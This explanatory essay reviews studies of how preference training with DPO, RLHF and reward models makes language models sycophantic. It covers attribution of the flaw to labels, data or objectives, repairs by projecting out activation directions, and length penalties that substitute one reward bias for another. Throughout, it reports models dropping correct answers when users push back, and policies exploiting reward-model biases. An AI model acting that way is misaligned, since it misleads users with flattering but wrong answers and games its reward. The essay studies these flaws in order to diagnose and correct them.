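In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly. They challenged each answer with 11 different replies, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that change from right to wrong, averaged over the 11 replies. The wording of the reply matters a great deal. One model never switched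 to a wrong answer after one of the replies, but did so 92 percent of the time after another.

These models learned directly from preference pairs through DPO, which makes them implicit reward models. Blank and colleagues did not fit a scalar reward model to the same pairs, so their results may not apply to scalar reward models.

### A rise with no visible examples

The main experiments used OLMo 3 7B, whose developer, Ai2, publishes the preference data and intermediate checkpoints. The sycophancy rate was 12.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6 percent after DPO and 33.0 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

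The DPO data contain about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. These labels are based on the assumption that the larger model usually answers better, not on a comparison of the responses. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from 23 models to select the chosen and rejected ones. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

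Only a conversation with several turns can show a model giving in to an objection. Blank and colleagues searched such conversations for users correcting the model and found just 11 cases that involved facts. The model didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. Changing the data still had large effects on how often models gave in.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Sycophancy rate (%) |
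|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6 |
| DPO on the GPT-4.1 pairs only | 21.1 |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 38.1 |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs, labels reversed | 0.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning on all chosen responses | 21.3 |

Reversing the labels leaves every prompt and response unchanged, so the labels are a cause of the rise. (The paper's main text gives 35 percent for the original order, but its detailed results give 38.1.) But the model trained on reversed labels learned to prefer a weak model's answers, not to stand by the truth. Its accuracy on the full exam was 39.3 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the model trained on the original labels. It still switched 82 percent of the time when the user named a specific wrong option. DPO had little room to raise the switching rate on such challenges, which was 97.5 percent before DPO and 96.7 percent after.

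### How ordinary answers could teach a model to give in

When one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, the best-fitting reward for a response is the logarithm of its frequency under the first model divided by its frequency under the second, as in the earlier example with lists. Qwen3 32B gives in to 13.6 percent of challenges and Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6 percent, so the reward would be ln(13.6/0.6) = 3.1 for giving in and ln(86.4/99.4) = −0.14 for standing firm. However, the pairs contain almost no challenges, so a network could learn these rewards only by generalising from other differences between the two models' answers, which it may not do.

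Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training 15 students with different pairs of teachers from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate with an R² of 0.76.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger teachers also tend to be more sycophantic. In the published results, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sizes predicts the student's rate about as well (R² of roughly 0.8). The two explanations make different predictions only when the smaller teacher is the more sycophantic one, and the results in those cases conflict. With OLMo 2, choosing the more sycophantic 7B model over the 32B one gave a rate of 17.9 percent and the reverse gave 11.9, which favours sycophancy as the explanation. But Qwen3 4B is slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3 14B (6.7 percent against 5.3), and choosing the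 4B model over the 14B one gave 6.6 percent while the reverse gave 24.5, which favours size. The students may be learning something broader than sycophancy, such as a readiness to do what the user asks.

### Contrast and imitation

Six other objectives that learn from both good and bad responses gave sycophancy rates of 32.4 to 44.5 percent on the same data, all above DPO's 31.6. The highest figure is unreliable, since nearly half of that model's replies to challenges contained no readable answer. Plain fine-tuning, which ignores the bad responses, raised the sycophancy rate by 8.8 points, compared with 19.1 for DPO. Its learning rate was five times DPO's, so too low a learning rate is unlikely to explain the smaller rise.

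The objective is therefore also a cause, although the flaw does not strictly need a contrastive one. Another comparison is needed to tell whether data and objective interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Under DPO, reversing the Qwen labels changes the rate by 37.5 points. The equivalent test under plain fine-tuning would imitate Qwen3 32B in one run and Qwen3 0.6B in another, but Blank and colleagues did not do this. If those runs gave, for example, 21 and 12 percent, the interaction would be 37.5 − 9 = 28.5 points. A large interaction seems likely, because DPO pushes away from the rejected model as well as towards the chosen one.

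DPO raises sycophancy only on some data. Tülu 3's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4 to 7.0 percent during its own DPO stage, for which a GPT model had judged the responses. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but used the two Qwen models to write the responses, DPO raised the rate to 27.0 percent.

This may explain some of the disagreement about where sycophancy starts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three benchmarks and found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a test in which users rebut a correct answer, escalating to justifications and citations, OLMo 3 already gave in 60.5 percent of the time before DPO, and this rose only to 63.8 percent afterward.

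In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used a milder challenge: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models they could test mostly kept their answers, while every later checkpoint gave in more often. The models already gave in after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Yao and colleagues also point out that an answer changes only when the user's influence outweighs the model's initial confidence, two factors that Blank and colleagues' rate does not separate.

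### Searching for the guilty pairs

If a few pairs were responsible, removing them should undo the rise. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri developed a way to find such pairs. They take prompts that a model answers differently before and after DPO, and average the difference in its activations between the two responses. This gives a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They then compute the same difference for each training pair, chosen minus rejected, and rank the pairs by how closely it lines up with that direction. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probe-based methods approximate a form of influence function, so many of the doubts about influence functions also apply to them.

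The original test concerned OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining cut this behaviour by 63 percent, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78 percent. The problem was visible in the top-ranked pairs, where the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Dropping all the pairs that involved four of the 20 teacher models reduced the behaviour most, by 84 percent.

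For sycophancy in OLMo 3, the same method barely helped, even after Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 pairs. A signal spread thinly over the whole dataset would explain this. Suppose 100,000 pairs together exert 1,000 units of push towards sycophancy. If 1,000 of the pairs supply one unit each, a good ranking can remove the whole push by deleting 1 percent of the data. If every pair supplies 0.01 units, no ranking can do better than deleting pairs at random. Deleting 23 percent of them, about the share of the real dataset that Blank and colleagues removed, would leave 770 units.

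Sycophancy would fall by even less than the push toward it, because the effect of more data levels off. Random samples of 10,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 Qwen pairs gave sycophancy rates of 14.3, 27.3, 31.1 and 33.0 percent. About 75,000 pairs are enough to match the full DPO stage, and removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs would still leave 200,000.

The search could also have failed because the probe measured the wrong thing, so Blank and colleagues tried a second method. It favours pairs whose chosen response becomes relatively more likely when a model is told to yield to social pressure. With OLMo's training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones. The method did work on Tulu 2.5, an older preference collection, so the case for a diffuse signal is fairly strong.

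Filtering may also fail for another reason. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out many habits unrelated to code, such as presenting both sides of an issue. It suggests that earlier training had already formed an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any later data can elicit it. That can't be the full explanation for OLMo 3's sycophancy, because reversing the labels on the same pairs nearly eliminates it. Teacher models can also pass on traits without a contrastive objective. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces two odd behaviours of a fine-tuned Gemini model largely to the model that wrote its training data.

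### Bias in the comparisons, the reward and the optimisation

A more familiar explanation of sycophancy is that people like to be agreed with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a preference would make a language model more sycophantic. They consider prompts that imply a false belief and divide the responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

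They first take the reward r as given. Ideal reinforcement learning multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where β is the optimisation pressure. Let p be the original share of agreeing responses, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting responses. After training, the share of agreeing responses is

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If a model initially agrees 20 percent of the time, agreement scores 1, correction scores 0 and β is 1, the share rises to 40 percent. Under the same conditions, a model that initially agrees 1 percent of the time rises to only 2.7 percent, so sycophancy increases less in a model that already corrects the user with high probability.

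Under weak pressure, the condition is that agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Strong pressure can reverse the outcome. Suppose agreement always scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and with β = 0.1 it becomes more common. With β = 1, m₁ is 2.7 and m₀ is 15.7, so the rare high-scoring corrections make agreement less common.

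Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one bear directly on which kind gets the higher reward. If Bradley-Terry fits the preferences, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections with probability 0.6, and the tenth wins with probability 0.01. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

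If the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the preference data, the loss can reverse the bias, so one cannot predict the result from the data alone. Shapira and colleagues construct preferences whose average log-odds favour agreement over correction by 0.32, yet Bradley-Terry training gives agreement an average reward 0.07 lower than correction.

The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and this rate was similar across reward model architectures. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score and fell on the others.

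This result supports the account of optimisation, but it is not very surprising, since selecting for a reward that favours agreement should select agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not trace the reward models' preference for agreement back to the training comparisons, so the claim that it comes from the data remains theoretical. They suggest one way to test this claim. If raters favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses.

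### Which experiment would tell them apart?

Shapira et al. and Blank et al. agree that training can magnify a small difference in reward. Shapira et al. attribute the difference to comparisons in which a response that agrees with the user is preferred to one that corrects them, but Blank et al. find that it can arise without such comparisons.

Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate every pair in the OLMo 3 data for agreement with the user. When exactly one response endorsed the user's belief, it was the chosen response 87.3 percent of the time if the belief was true, but only 10.6 percent of the time if it was false. A reward fitted to these comparisons should favour correcting false beliefs, but the trained model gave in more often. Sycophantic agreement can therefore arise without comparisons that favour endorsing false beliefs. Such comparisons may still be a cause in data labelled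 by people, but most of these pairs were not labelled that way.

However, agreement in the text may not be the right thing to count. Yang and colleagues measured activations instead and found that the chosen responses lay further along a "sycophancy direction" than the rejected ones in all three of their model families, including OLMo 3. Shapira and colleagues' analysis also treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited comparisons for each, so it leaves out generalisation from one kind of prompt to another, on which Blank and colleagues' result depends entirely.

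The accounts make different predictions for a dataset with no relevant comparisons. About 33,000 of the OLMo 3 pairs have a prompt that expresses a belief or opinion, and researchers could remove these along with every conversation in which a user objects. Two versions of the same language model, equally capable but differing in sycophancy, would then write the chosen and rejected responses, which would also separate the effect of sycophancy from that of model size. If the student still became more sycophantic, and became less sycophantic with the labels reversed, neutral pairs would be enough to increase sycophancy. If it did not, the earlier rise probably came from the difference in the teachers' ability or from the removed pairs.

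A second dataset would test the other account. Each prompt would contain a false belief, and human raters would compare two responses from the same model. Training on each dataset with DPO, plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and a scalar reward model would show whether the objective matters equally for both datasets. The reward model can be tested directly by checking whether, after a challenge, it scores giving in higher than repeating the correct answer.

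## Does a repair that works show where the flaw came from?

A repair can remove a flaw without changing the part of the original training that introduced it. People commonly argue that if new data, a penalty or an edit removes a flaw, the flaw must have been in whatever the repair changed. If the repair changed only one factor, that factor is a cause under the definition used so far, but this identifies only one way to change the flaw and doesn't answer the narrower question of what introduced it.

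### Two sources, the same repairs

Two versions of the earlier reward model, which has a single weight on length, are each trained on 60 pairs of equally good responses. Model A has a correct loss, but its labels favour the longer response by 36 to 24. Model B has evenly split labels, but its code contains the mistake that subtracts a tenth of the weight from the average loss. Both models end with a weight of 0.405.

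| Change | Model A's weight | Model B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Subtract 0.405 from the longer response's score after training | 0 | 0 |
| Add a penalty of 0.1 times the size of the weight | 0 | 0 |
| Drop a third of the pairs in which people chose the longer response | 0 | 0 |
| Make the labels even | 0 | 0.405 |
| Correct the code | 0.405 | 0 |

The first three repairs work on both models, so their success doesn't show where the flaw came from. Only the last two changes distinguish the models, because they remove a suspected fault without adding a push in the opposite direction. Dropping a third of the pairs balances model A's labels, but it leaves model B with 20 pairs that favour long responses and 30 that favour short ones, a bias that happens to cancel the faulty loss.

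Subtracting from the score has to work equally well on both, since the finished models are identical. Any edit made after training will have the same effect on two models with the same weights and the same read-out, however they were trained.

Repairing the data doesn't necessarily give better evidence of where a flaw came from. The weights that Wang and colleagues put on the Skywork pairs could have counteracted a preference from pretraining, as could the extra pairs used to correct for vagueness.

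A related problem arises when researchers ask which layer of a language model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that editing weights could change a stored fact even when those weights were not where causal tracing, a standard method, located the fact. The tracing results did not show which layer would be best to edit to replace one fact with another. Whether causal tracing finds the wrong place or an edit can override a fact from somewhere else, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

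### Projecting a direction out of the activations

Fein and colleagues repair finished reward models by removing a direction from their hidden states. To find the direction for length, they take verbose and concise correct answers to the same maths questions and record the hidden state at the last token of each. The direction p is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

p = (mean h of verbose answers − mean h of concise answers) / (length of that difference).

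They then subtract the part of each hidden state h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

The strength α is 1 for the three main repairs, which removes that part completely. For uncertainty, the two groups are answers with and without the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For the position of an answer in a list, the team finds several directions, makes them perpendicular to each other and removes them all.

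With a linear scalar head, the score is w · h + b, so the repair lowers it by α(p · h)(w · p). Suppose w · p is 0.5, and p · h is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The direction adds 1.5 points to the verbose answer's score and 0.5 to the concise one's, so removing it completely (α = 1) removes the 1-point advantage it gave the verbose answer. If w · p is −0.5, the same repair removes a 1-point penalty on the verbose answer.

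The table shows the effect on the three flaws, in percentage points. As before, the measures are the accuracy gap between verbose and concise correct answers, the accuracy lost when a correct answer sounds unsure, and the standard deviation across answer positions on maths questions.

| Reward model | Length gap | Uncertainty penalty | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 |
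| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 |

The repair nearly eliminated the uncertainty penalty in all cases and shrank most of the length gaps, but its effect on position was inconsistent. The largest drop in average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 0.8 points, from 70.1 to 69.3. But DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, so the repair removed its only useful cue and left it at about chance level.

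The length results show why we can't identify a flaw's source from the repair. DeBERTa's length bias has the opposite sign from that of the newer models and probably arose differently, yet the same repair reduces both.

### "Simple" and "complex" flaws

Fein and colleagues call length, uncertainty and position biases simple, and sycophancy and sensitivity to model style complex. For sycophancy, they removed the direction that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, this reduced how often the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model sided with a wrong user from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But when the model would otherwise have been wrong and the user suggested the right answer, it also reduced how often the model followed the user, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. For the Allen AI model on maths questions, both rates got worse.

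We should expect this if agreement with a right user and agreement with a wrong user lie along the same direction. Agreement itself may be simple to represent, but the flaw is agreement when the user is wrong, and removing a direction for agreement cannot remove only that.

For style, the team measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 in one case. The team argues that removing a single direction could not eliminate this sensitivity, but does not report testing this. In a separate test, classifiers could tell the two style groups apart only moderately well from the hidden states, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85. Removing one direction reduced the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length in most of the models. Style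 is therefore harder to detect than length, but the test is not strong evidence that removing style requires many directions.

A bias is "simple" here if a linear repair works on it. Fein and colleagues also attribute the simple biases to spurious correlations, but their experiments don't establish this because they did not vary the training data, loss or backbone one at a time. Model B's length bias would count as simple, and it came from a faulty loss with balanced data. A complex flaw could come from ordinary preference labels, for example if annotators reward agreement only on certain subjects.

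How well the repair works also seems to depend on the backbone. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, yet removing the length direction closed most of the gap in the larger Qwen model and only about a quarter of it in Llama. A similar repair for overconfidence raised the correlation between the confidence a reward model favoured and its actual correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Llama. Whether a flaw counts as simple may therefore be better evidence of how a backbone represents a feature than of where the preference came from.

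### A length penalty with a side effect

A repair can also remove one flaw and produce another. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against the Skywork V2 reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The experiment subtracted a length penalty from each score:

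new reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

It used three values of λ with four seeds each. The table gives the averages, with the model before this training in the first column.

| Measure | Before | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
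| Stated confidence on the open questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, but the model became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Neither of these last two changes occurred in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty is a cause of both. The penalty did not clearly affect sycophancy.

The proposed explanation is that the policy began to earn reward through confidence instead of length. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and a length penalty discourages the extra words that express doubt. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure whether the policy relied more on confidence to earn reward. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from a fall in accuracy rather than a rise in confidence.

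The strongest penalty, λ = 8, also did more than undo a length bias. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average response, and λ = 8 removed 34. The milder penalty returned length to about where it started, and its side effects were too small to distinguish from noise with four seeds. Even at λ = 8, the 95 percent interval for open-question accuracy runs from 29 to 52 percent. The experiment also covers only one policy and one reward model.

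### Why fixed tests can miss the difference

None of this need show up in tests of the reward model itself. Developers usually run these tests on a fixed collection of prompts and responses, which *Reward Bias Substitution* calls the audit distribution. The policy's own outputs after training are a different collection. Three outcomes matter most:

- **A real repair** raises the true reward of the policy's outputs and leaves other irrelevant features alone.
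- **A substitution** changes another irrelevant feature and does not raise the true reward.
- **An overcorrection** lowers the true reward without changing another irrelevant feature.

The paper proves that these outcomes can produce identical results under every score computed on the audit distribution, even scores that use the true reward. The same is true of a fourth outcome, in which the true reward rises but another irrelevant feature also changes.

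The proof uses responses with three numerical features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the learned reward is length + confidence + quality, and the repair subtracts length. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set. Four starting policies give these features the same averages and spreads but different correlations.

Ideal training follows the same formula as in the analysis of sycophancy, except that the factor is e^(reward/β). A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point. If the features are normally distributed with variance 1, removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by −ρ/β, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting policy. The table uses β = 1.

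| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the policy's longer responses tend to be less confident and slightly better, so pushing less hard for length makes its responses more confident and slightly worse. The audit set contains the same responses and scores in all four rows, so no calculation on it can show which row applies. The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 with confidence, which makes confidence fall, but the definition of substitution counts a change in either direction.

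The theorem assumes that each prompt gets a single response and that training reaches the ideal policy exactly. Rewards and features must be bounded, so the proof cuts off the normal distributions at some large value. No feature may duplicate the others in the audit set, and each must be able to vary while the rest stay fixed.

The audit set must also differ from the starting policy's outputs. If they were the same and β were known, reweighting the audit responses by e^(reward/β) would estimate the result of training. The estimate would be poor if training favoured responses that the starting policy rarely gives.

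The four policies differ and the scores contain no information about them, which makes the theorem less surprising. It shows that fixed tests can fail to separate the outcomes, but not that they usually fail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment on ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the models' scores selected the best of several responses, and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Such tests are useful, but a repair could easily do well on them and still work badly.

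### Better evidence

The most direct improvement is to test the outputs that the repaired reward model selects or trains a policy to produce. Fein and colleagues did this with sets of 64 responses to the same prompt, comparing their projection with an existing method that fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. The curve reduced the size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model chooses among responses to the same prompt, where the average size of the correlation rose slightly from 0.10 to 0.12 with the curve and fell to 0.04 with the projection. On maths questions, the selected responses were correct 62.1 percent of the time without a repair, 61.2 percent with the curve and 62.8 percent with the projection.

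Tests should also cover related flaws. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's outputs, with two or more starting policies of different origins. It surveys 30 published methods and finds that none has enough reported results to establish a real repair. It also suggests applying the repair at partial strength. If partial strength raises the true reward and full strength lowers it, the repair was too strong. If every strength lowers it, the repair is probably removing useful information.

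Checking whether a repair also fixes related flaws can help with diagnosis too. If a loss makes the reward model learn too much from pairs whose hidden states are far apart, correcting the loss should improve accuracy on subtle pairs and reduce any length bias it caused. There is no particular reason to expect a length penalty to do both.

When researchers predict the size of a repair's effect in advance, they are less likely to be right by chance than when they predict only that the flaw will shrink. *Reward Bias Substitution* made such predictions for simulated preferences. In one case of substitution, its formulas predicted that true reward would change by −0.0938, and the average change over 50 simulations was −0.0935. The paper made no numerical prediction for the language model trained with a length penalty.

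Models A and B show how predicting a repair's result could test the diagnosis behind it. Someone who thinks the labels are the only source of the bias can calculate the new weight before dropping a third of the pairs in which the chosen response is longer. For model A, the remaining labels are split 24 to 24, so the predicted weight is zero, which is correct. For model B, they are split 20 to 30, so the predicted weight is ln(20/30) = −0.405, but the actual weight is zero. The repair removes model B's bias completely, but the wrong prediction shows that the labels were not the only source of that bias.
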